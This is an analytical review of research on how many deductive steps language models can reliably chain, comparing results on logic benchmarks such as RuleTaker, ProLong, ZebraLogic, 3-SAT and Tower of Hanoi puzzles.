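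RuleTaker models have similar weaknesses. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a proof needed, the models' answer should have changed from true to false, but it did only 81% of the time. They also tested the models on hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the largest set of rules, the model trained on questions up to depth 5 answered 76.7% of questions correctly, while the one trained only up to depth 1 answered 97.5% correctly. Most of the errors came from a type of question that was very rare in the training data.

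Gaskell and colleagues trained a second model to change problems in ways that would fool a RuleTaker model. The second model could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that implied it, and a logic program then worked out the new correct answer. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.4%, though the changes were meant to cause errors, so this is not a fair estimate for typical problems. The attacks never worked when the proof used no sentences from the text, but they worked 19% of the time when it used one, 30% when it used two, and 47% when it used three or more. In one common failure, the second model deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof and the RuleTaker model still answered "true". Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the RuleTaker model searched backwards from the question and stopped too early.

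### Models with only a prompt

Prompting a model, rather than training it on generated problems, reduces the risk that it has merely learned patterns in how the problems were generated. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset for testing prompted models. Each problem describes a chain of categories, such as cats being carnivores and carnivores being mammals, and asks whether something is true of a particular individual. The proofs have one, three or five steps, and every step applies an if-then rule. The dataset uses only this form of inference, partly to keep the problems within reach of the models of the time. Saparov and He also added distractor sentences to block shortcuts.

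The categories can match the real world, contradict it, or be invented. With invented categories, a model can't recall the answer from pretraining and has to use the rules in the prompt. The prompt also contains solved examples with their reasoning. Because the sentences are simple, a program can translate each line of the model's reasoning back into logic and check it.

Saparov and He tested the original GPT-3 and several models derived from it, including InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models were good at individual steps, even with invented categories. They had more trouble when several valid steps were available, and a wrong choice often led to an incomplete proof and a wrong answer. This happened much less when the categories matched the real world, so the depth a model could reach depended partly on whether it already knew the subject. Unlike in PRover,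 answer accuracy was a reasonable guide to proof accuracy, provided the checker accepted proofs that skipped obvious steps.

A 2023 sequel, PrOntoQA-OOD, added a complete set of deduction rules, including proof by contradiction, as well as proofs that combine these rules. Its scores depend on how many worked examples fit in the prompt. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) gave most models eight examples but GPT-2 only three, because GPT-2 could take only 1,024 tokens of input.

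*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) also found, across 50 tasks, that language models did fairly well on single steps but struggled to connect them. Its remedy resembles ProofWriter's loop, except that the model chooses what to derive. One call to the model selects statements from the text that look useful for the question, and a second call draws a conclusion from them, which is added to the text for the next round (*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, 2022). On ten logic tasks, this more than doubled the performance of a model with 7 billion parameters, using five examples per prompt and no fine-tuning. The model was evidently better at single deductions than its ordinary answers suggested.

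Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LogiEval*, tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini Pro and three smaller models on about 1,600 yes/no questions. Their chains have one to five steps and draw on 33 inference rules and patterns. One five-step problem has this form:

- If P then Q.
- If Q then R.
- P or S.
- If S then T.
- If T then U.

One example of a chained deduction has five rules: if P then Q, if Q then R, P or S, if S then T, and if T then U. If R is false, U must be true. The first two rules combine into "if P then R", so P is false. S must then be true, which makes T true and therefore U. Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, turned such chains into short stories about everyday situations, and people checked the results. The prompt told the tested models to reason step by step but gave no solved examples.

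Patel and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from about 68% at depth 1 to 43% at depth 5. These averages include both large and small models, so they understate what the best one could do. Even so, 68% on single steps is low for a yes/no test, which suggests that many errors came from unfamiliar forms of inference rather than from depth. The 43% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the models must have favoured the wrong answer. In the sample chains given for each depth, the conclusion always follows from the premises, so the correct answer is "yes". If most of the test is like that, a model that answers "no" whenever it fails to follow the chain would score below 50%. They also found that longer written reasoning was not associated with better results.

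### Why the scores at depth 5 do not form one curve

| System | Training on the task | What counts as correct | Depth 1 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | About 70,000 questions, up to depth 5 | True/false answer | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| PRover | The same | Exact proof | 93.2% | 65.1% |
| ProofWriter, step by step | Single steps from problems up to depth 3 | Proof | 95.4% | 87.8% |
| Six prompted models on Multi-LogiEval | None | Yes/no answer | 68% | 43% |

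The first and last rows measure different things, so they don't show that deduction got much worse between 2020 and 2024. RuleTaker's score measures how well a model can learn one generator's problems, which use one form of rule and a small stock of sentence templates. The Multi-LogiEval score measures how well models handle dozens of forms of inference, in varied prose, without task-specific training. The RuleTaker model was also still reliable at the greatest depth tested, so its score shows only that its reliable depth on these problems was at least 5.

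In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, practice on similarly worded text made a large difference to RoBERTa's scores. They paid people to rewrite RuleTaker facts and rules in their own words, so "Alan is young" might become "Alan is on the young side". The copy of RoBERTa trained on the original templates up to depth 5 scored 73.6% on the rewritten problems at depth 1 and 25.4% at depth 4. Another copy, trained on the templates up to depth 3 and also on rewritten problems, scored 99.3% and 90.1%. The underlying logic was the same kind in both cases, so most of the 65-point gap at depth 4 must come from familiarity with the wording. A prompted model gets no such practice, so its score at any depth depends on how well it handles the wording as well as how far it can follow a chain.

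## How deep do reasoning models chain rules?

GPT-5.5 chained rules accurately to a depth of about 16 on ProLong, a dataset of problems up to 22 steps deep that Al-Negheimish and colleagues published in October 2026. Depth 16 is roughly three times the depth of the main tests from 2020 to 2024. GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight reasoning models tested, and most of the others were close to guessing beyond depth 10. These results depend heavily on how much the problems branch, and models of the same period did much better on some other kinds of proof.

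### How ProLong builds a problem

A program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion:

1. It starts with a conclusion about one or two objects and creates a rule that leads to it, most often with two conditions.
2. It treats one condition as a new conclusion that needs a chain one step shorter. The other conditions get chains of random length, up to the same limit.
3. It repeats this for every condition until the chains end, and records the statements at the ends as facts.
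4. It copies the facts for a second set of objects and alters one of them, so that the same conclusion about those objects has no proof.
5. It shuffles the rules and facts.

Each set of rules and facts therefore comes with two questions, one provable and one not. A hundred sets at each even depth from 0 to 22 give 200 problems per depth, or 2,400 in all. The problems stay in Prolog, so models can't use what they know about the real world. Models also have to track the order of objects, since a rule may state that *p* holds for X and Y if *q* holds for Y and X.

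Because most conditions start a chain of their own, the problems grow much faster than their depth. The table gives medians.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Statements in a full proof | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 8 | 51 | 138 | 119 | 1,329 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 4,255 | 45,870 |

At depth 20, the proof length is about 1,820 because the proof uses every rule once, so calling it a 20-step chain is misleading. For each question, about half of the facts concern the other question's objects. Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe every fact as necessary, which is true only of the two questions together.

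### Where the models failed

The eight models were released between February and April 2026. All of them solved the shallowest problems almost perfectly, so they could parse the notation. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate through depth 16, then fell to 67% at depth 20. If "reliable" means at least 50% accuracy after correcting for guessing, its maximum reliable depth is at least 16 but less than 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22.

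The paper gives exact averages for four models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B): 97.8% at depth 4, 89.5% at depth 6, 84.3% at depth 8 and 69.8% at depth 10. Corrected for guessing, their average maximum reliable depth is 4 at a 90% threshold and 8 at a 50% threshold. The smallest of the four has only 4 billion parameters, so the average understates what the best of them could do.

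*Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier abstract of the same work by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, reported that all eight models fall to chance as depth grows. The October results don't support this for GPT-5.5, which was still clearly better than guessing at depth 20.

The researchers' caveat about the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for most models, applies mainly to the two Qwen3.5 models. Only their outputs kept getting longer as problems got deeper, and they often reached the limit. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, so most of their runs probably stayed well below it.

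The short outputs also suggest that the strongest models skipped parts of the proof or worked through them without writing them down. A line of a depth-20 problem takes about seven tokens, so just listing the 4,255 statements in the proof would take nearly 30,000. ProLong therefore measures how far models get when the amount of reasoning is left up to them, and they might get further if they had to go through every branch.

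### Depth, text length and number of steps

Deeper ProLong problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran the second experiment described earlier, with questions of different depths about the same text. Both depth and length lowered accuracy.

In the statistical analysis of this experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in text length (on a logarithmic scale) cut the odds of a correct answer by about 42%, and an increase of one standard deviation in depth cut them by about 30%. Both effects were statistically significant. At depth 10, the two experiments gave nearly the same accuracy, 69.8% and 68.3%, as expected, since their problems were equally deep and about equally long.

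However, the experiment doesn't separate depth from proof length. A conclusion at depth 4 typically takes about nine rules to prove, while one at depth 10 takes about 95. The extra errors could come from the longer chain or from the dozens of extra branches.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls branching separately from chain length. Each problem starts with a single chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules. A program then adds 5 to 20 conditions or alternatives to those rules without lengthening the chain, so a depth-20 problem needs only 20 rules, about one-ninetieth as many as in ProLong. The program can also add up to 20 distractor rules. A language model translates the result into ordinary English, and a theorem prover checks that the translation preserves the logic.

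They tested eight models on 2,880 of these problems, 720 at each depth. Performance fell as chains got longer and as rules got more complicated. The drop with chain length is good evidence that depth matters even in proofs much smaller than ProLong's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and distractors affected it and GPT-5.4 less than they affected the other models. Each combination of settings has only three problems, so the results are informative only when pooled.

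How deep a model can reason also depends on the kind of rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the one provable conclusion out of four. When every rule had the form "if A then B", they trained it to 90% accuracy on problems up to 96 steps deep. With rules that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", they went up to depth 14.

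Those are the deepest problems tested, so they don't show the model's limit. The model was also trained on the same kind of problem, as the RuleTaker models were, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 would be unfair. On the richer problems at depth 8, the model scored 34% before training, when guessing would get 25%, and 90% afterwards, so its low initial score was not a fixed limit for a model of its size.

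### Filling in the blanks of a proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou published results in May 2026 that look much better for long reasoning. Their test uses formal proofs in which each line states a conclusion, the rule that justifies it and the statements the rule uses. A program blanks out 30% to 90% of these items, along with some of the assumptions. For example, a line that derives B from "A" and "if A then B" might lose both its conclusion and the name of its rule. The model must fill every blank, and a proof checker tests the completed proof. A single wrong entry can make the answer wrong, and guessing is almost useless.

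The main set has 300 proofs of 3 to 64 lines, with a median of 25. The best four of 24 models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (98%), Gemini 3 Pro (96%), GPT-5.2 (90%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (89%). The checker allowed small slips such as missing outer parentheses; with a strict checker, the scores were 82% to 97%. These four models' accuracy fell gently as proofs got longer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly fell. All but a couple of the weakest 14 models dropped to nearly zero accuracy by 30 to 35 lines.

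The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The number of lines in these proofs measures their length rather than their depth, and the longest has only 64 lines. A ProLong proof of that length has a depth of 8 or 9, and GPT-5.5 also did well at that depth.

Filling in blanks is easier in some ways, because the visible parts of the proof show where the argument is going and a model can usually work through it line by line. The problems also involve few basic statements (a median of three), so the model has few facts to search. The models also differed, since Al-Negheimish and colleagues didn't test any Gemini model.

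But the visible parts of the proof can't be the whole explanation. In another of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks, models had to write a complete proof from the premises. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 99% of 400 problems right. The shortest correct proof any model found for each problem had a median length of 19 lines, so strong models could evidently plan and write proofs of this size without a template.

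The models did much worse on a harder set of 50 proofs with 323 to 946 lines. GPT-5.4 completed 38% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34%, GPT-5.2 32% and Claude Opus 4.5 6%. The individual lines were easier on average, because very few were completely blanked out.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate per line had stayed the same as on the short proofs, it would have completed about 74% of 400-line proofs, the median length in this set. The margin of error, about 13 percentage points, is too small to explain the gap between that figure and the actual result. The 30-minute time limit may have caused some of the failures, since Arkoudas and Batzoglou counted a missing answer as wrong. Still, the nearly flat curve up to 64 lines can't be extended to hundreds of lines.

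### Do reasoning models go deeper than standard ones?

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on 900 problems with an average depth of 6. Each problem has between 2 and 19 valid proofs, and the prompt asked for as many different ones as possible. A language model translated each answer into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked it. This method agreed with human experts on about 95% of proofs.

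The most useful comparisons are between versions of the same model with and without thinking. The table shows how often each version gave at least one valid proof.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 61.7% |

With 900 problems, the margin of error on each score is about three percentage points, so all three gains are probably real. But the gains differ too much in size to treat "reasoning" as one fixed improvement. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 96.1% of the problems.

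Success rates fell with depth for both kinds of model, but more steeply for standard models, so the advantage of reasoning grew on deeper problems. These rates probably overstate how reliably a model can follow one particular chain, because a model could fail on several proofs and still get credit for another. Most models succeeded slightly more often on problems with more valid proofs. Wu and colleagues also found that even the best models missed many of the alternatives, with Gemini 3 Pro finding about 60% of the valid proofs.

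A small study reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Collapses*, gave five models 100 problems from ProofWriter and 100 about family relationships. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other allowed intermediate steps. They report that reasoning helped GPT-5 a little at shallow depths and lowered its accuracy beyond depth 2. On ProofWriter, the gap was already large at depth 2:

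| Prompt for GPT-5 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Reasoning allowed | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

I would give this result very little weight. There were only about 20 problems at each of the five depths. More importantly, guessing would get a third to a half of the answers right, so 0% is too low to indicate weak reasoning. Two of the other models got 0% with both prompts at every depth listed for ProofWriter. Most likely, the scoring program failed to find or recognise many of the answers. In addition, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it may well have reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked only for a label.

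### A lost chain and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the month after the ProLong paper, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This setting has little in common with the one in which GPT-5.5 failed on many problems of depth 20.

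The biggest difference between ProLong and Lean is that Lean checks the model's steps. If Lean rejects an invalid step, the model can try again, while on ProLong the model gets one attempt and no warning about mistakes.

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time. Without a checker, it completes 20 steps in a row 82% of the time and 1,820 steps almost never. If a checker catches every error and the model gets five independent tries at each step, it completes 17 million steps 99.8% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a checker can't tell whether a valid step leads anywhere useful, so the true benefit is smaller. But the example shows why a model that makes occasional mistakes can still produce a very long correct proof.

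Models are much less reliable when they have to check proofs themselves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four strong models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, 41 of them correct, and asked whether each contained an error. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 69% of the proofs correctly, less than the 82% it would have scored by calling every proof correct.

Large mathematical projects can also use far more computation than ProLong, where each answer came from a single run of one model. As an indication of scale, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on a different proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

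The Riemann proof also had human guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Models get no human guidance on ProLong, but its problems require much less, because only one rule could prove each conclusion.

The 17 million lines of Lean include every branch of the proof, so they don't measure its depth. The number of lines also depends on how the proof is written. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a later version with only 76,000 lines.

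## How large a logic grid puzzle can models solve?

In 2024, the best standard models could solve most logic grids with three houses and three attributes, but few with four of each. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 then solved most puzzles with up to ten billion possible arrangements. Unlike ProLong's problems, these puzzles may force a solver to try an entry and later undo it.

### A small zebra puzzle

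Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses, numbered from left to right. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in house 1.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in house 1.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
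- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour to the left, so he can't be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. Eric is therefore in house 3, with the cook in house 2. Arnold isn't in house 1, so he is the cook in house 2. That leaves Peter in house 1 with the tea. The photographer isn't in house 1 either, so he is Eric, and Peter is the gardener.

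Without the clues, the values of each attribute can go into *N* houses in *N*! ways (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1). A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes, counting names as an attribute, therefore has (*N*!)ᴹ possible arrangements. This puzzle has 216, a 4×4 puzzle has 331,776 and a 6×6 puzzle has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

### Why size is not depth

These numbers measure how much there is to search, which is only indirectly related to depth. For example, one way to conclude that the tea is in house 1 takes six steps: the milk is not in house 1, so it is in house 3, so Eric is in house 3, so Arnold is in house 2, so the water is in house 2, so the tea is in house 1. A shorter route has a depth of only 2. The milk is not in house 1, and neither is the water, because Arnold drinks it and lives elsewhere, so the tea must be in house 1.

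*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) treats zebra puzzles as a test of breadth for a similar reason, since a solution has to satisfy all the clues at once. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, came closer to measuring depth by asking for the position of a single item. They found that models were mostly limited to a few consecutive steps.

Size also doesn't measure how the clues interact. One clue may place an item outright, while another only rules out one house. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each puzzle 32 times through Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, and counted the conflicts, which are points where Z3 reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. A solver can typically work straight forward from the clues when there are no conflicts, but needs a lot of trial and error when there are many. A puzzle with no conflicts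 can still need a long chain of deductions, so this count doesn't measure depth either.

### Results on ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. A program draws a random solution, lists clues that are true of it, and deletes clues as long as only one solution remains possible. The prompt includes one solved example, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Random guessing would solve about 6% of the smallest puzzles and almost none of the others.

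| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
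| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |

The largest Llama model has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was twice as accurate on the smallest puzzles but almost no more accurate on puzzles with more than a million possible arrangements, where the reasoning models gained most. The ranking of the top two models is less certain, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result.

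More attempts also helped GPT-4o, but only if someone who already knew the answer picked out the correct attempt. With 128 attempts per puzzle, it produced a correct grid at least once for 69% of puzzles, close to o1-preview's score. Filling the grid with the most common entries across the attempts solved only 38%. Among the largest puzzles, GPT-4o produced a correct grid within 128 attempts for only 7%.

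Accuracy falls quickly from one size to the next, which the broad bands don't show. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.5% of 3×3 puzzles, 37.5% of 3×4 and 10% of 4×4. The 95% confidence intervals at 3×3 (47–76%) and 4×4 (4–23%) don't overlap. The paper's overall figure for the model is 33.4%, slightly below the one in the table, so it probably analysed a different version.

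Puzzles with search spaces of similar size sometimes differed in difficulty. Claude solved 37.5% of puzzles with four houses and three attributes, which have 13,824 possible arrangements, and 15% of those with five houses and two attributes, which have 14,400. Part of that gap could be luck.

### Irrelevant clues

In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) added irrelevant clues to make puzzles harder without changing the grid. One such clue states that the person who plays handball knows that snails are molluscs. They tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on the same puzzles with and without these clues.

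On 4×5 puzzles, which have about 8 million possible arrangements, adding five irrelevant clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 15 percentage points, to 42%. The standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could be from about 1 to 29 points. Averaged over all the sizes tested, the drop was only 3 points, because o3-mini solved the small puzzles easily with or without the extra clues.

o3-mini scored 88% on ZebraLogic puzzles of roughly this size, and Bruun and Smart attribute the whole difference to the irrelevant clues. A 15-point effect can't account for a 46-point gap. The 88% is an average over five sizes, some of them easier than 4×5. Bruun and Smart's generator also uses more types of clue, which may make its puzzles harder. The language is a less likely cause, since o3-mini did about equally well in English and Danish. A grid size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the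 puzzles come from the same generator.

### Later models and larger grids

With high reasoning effort, o3-mini solved 91.7% of ZebraLogic. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still led the official leaderboard in June 2026, although the model dates from January 2025. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to 2026 models, and a top score this high leaves little room for the test to show differences between them.

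Skaisgiris and colleagues created ZebraExtreme, a harder set of 400 puzzles ranging from 7×5 to 8×10. The largest have about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Without a solver, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which answers without a separate thinking stage, solved 0.5% of the set, and the thinking version solved 1.25%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved none, because every attempt hit the limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. A system in which gpt-oss-20b translated the clues and a solver did the search solved 84.75%.

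These are small models with limited reasoning budgets, so their scores don't show how well GPT-5.5 or newer models could solve grids of this size.

The same researchers also ran three versions of Qwen3-4B on the original ZebraLogic, again without a solver. The instruct version solved 66.1% of the puzzles, twice as many as Llama-3.1-405B, though it has about a hundredth of the parameters. The base configuration, a hybrid that can answer with or without thinking, solved 52.7%, and the thinking version solved only 27.5%.

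Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which probably explains the thinking Qwen3's low score better than their suggestion that longer reasoning confused it. o1-preview averaged more than 5,300 thinking tokens on these puzzles. The cell scores are also evidence that Qwen3 ran out of tokens. A wrong grid usually has some correct cells, which is how GPT-4o got 50% of cells right while solving only 32% of puzzles. The thinking Qwen3 got 13.5% of cells right, and the puzzles it solved, which were mostly small, contain about 14% of all cells. Its failed attempts must have added almost no correct cells, probably because most of them ended without a usable grid.

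### Training with a solver

A solver can also help during training without being used at test time. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Z3 this way in reinforcement learning on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles. The model wrote each deduction in English and in a formal language that Z3 could check. It received rewards for correct final answers and for deductions that were valid and new, meaning that they followed from the clues but not from the steps already accepted. It received penalties for contradictions. At test time, the model attempted 700 other puzzles from the same set without Z3.

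| Model | Before training, better of two prompts | Rewards for answers only, better of two prompts | Rewards for answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

For three of the four models, most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers, and the step rewards added 6 to 7 points. For the smallest model, the step rewards mattered more.

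Rewarding only new deductions was important. When Ali and colleagues removed that reward but kept the other checks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score fell to 61.4%, lower than with rewards for answers alone. Its failed attempts grew from about 9 steps to 49 and contained far more contradictions.

Part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the output limit of 8,192 tokens, which may have been too few for the untrained thinking model. After training, its successful solutions took 22 steps with the reward for new deductions, compared with 35 without it.

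The next table compares the trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on square grids.

| Grid | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 216 | 62.5% | 93.1% |
| 4×4 | 331,776 | 10% | 85.2% |
| 5×5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0% | 39.3% |
| 6×6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0% | 3.0% |

At a 50% threshold, the largest reliable square grid is 3×3 for Claude and 4×4 for Qwen3. At 90%, it is 2×2 for Claude and 3×3 for Qwen3. Going from 3×3 to 4×4 is a large step because it multiplies the number of arrangements by about 1,500. The comparison favours Qwen3, which was trained on the same kind of puzzle, as the RuleTaker models were. Each Qwen3 figure is also based on only 23 to 33 puzzles.

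### Random 3-SAT

In a 3-SAT problem, the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition lists three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and holds if at least one is met. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to set them.

Researchers can change the difficulty of these problems without adding variables by changing the number of conditions per variable. Problems with few conditions per variable almost always have a solution, while those with many almost never do and quickly lead to contradictions. Random problems are hardest at about 4.27 conditions per variable, where about half have a solution.

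In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues tested models on problems with up to ten variables, written as menu choices for people with different tastes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on easy problems, but their accuracy fell to about 10% on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on hard problems than the others were on easy ones.

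R1 was also nearly perfect on Horn-SAT, a simpler type of problem that a program can solve by chaining if-then rules like those in Tessa's problem. Its remaining errors on 3-SAT therefore probably came more from search than from individual deductions.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 2,700 3-SAT problems. Many models called nearly every problem solvable, which can produce a high accuracy score without any reasoning. The study therefore used pairs of almost identical problems, one solvable and one not, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. It concludes that current models, including GPT-5, have very limited ability on 3-SAT, particularly above 25 variables.

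The stronger GPT-5 Pro may solve larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), it solved every satisfiability problem up to the sixth difficulty level, while most other models began to fail at the third.

The limit also depends on the type of condition. When each condition had two options instead of three, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model judged nearly all pairs correctly, even with more than 50 variables. Fast methods exist for these problems because ruling out one option forces the other.

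## Did reasoning models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi?

On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of early-2025 reasoning models fell to zero at around eight or nine disks. But each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes mistakes at a steady rate per move would show a similar drop. Most of the evidence suggests that these models knew the method but could not carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. This does not explain why they also failed on some puzzles that take far fewer moves.

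### Why two more disks make such a difference

You can move *n* disks by moving the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the goal, then the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The first and last steps are each the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1.

Under the constant-error formula, a model with per-move accuracy *p* solves the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, with probability *p*²⁵⁵. To solve it half the time, the model needs a *p* of 0.5 to the power 1/255, or about 99.73%. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves and requires 99.93%. Adding two disks therefore means the error rate per move must fall to about a quarter of what it was, from 0.27% to 0.07%.

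| Disks | Moves | Per-move accuracy needed for even odds | Chance of success if per-move accuracy is 99.73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% | 92% |
| 6 | 63 | 98.9% | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 99.86% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | Almost 0 |

In the last column, the model is equally accurate on every move, yet its success rate drops from 84% with six disks to 6% with ten. The decline looks sudden when plotted against the number of disks, but gradual when plotted against the number of moves.

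### Apple's four puzzles

The argument over "collapse" began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in June 2025 and later published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They tested models on four puzzles:

- The Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the one empty space or jump over a checker of the other colour.
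- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

A program played through each answer and rejected it at the first illegal move. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

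"The Illusion of Thinking" found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. The pattern also appeared when both kinds had the same total number of tokens, which let the standard models make more attempts.

Most of the accuracy figures appear only in graphs, but the text gives the points at which DeepSeek-R1 failed:

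| Puzzle | Moves needed at size *n* | Size at which R1 collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, but almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct at eight or more. Near the point of failure, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left.

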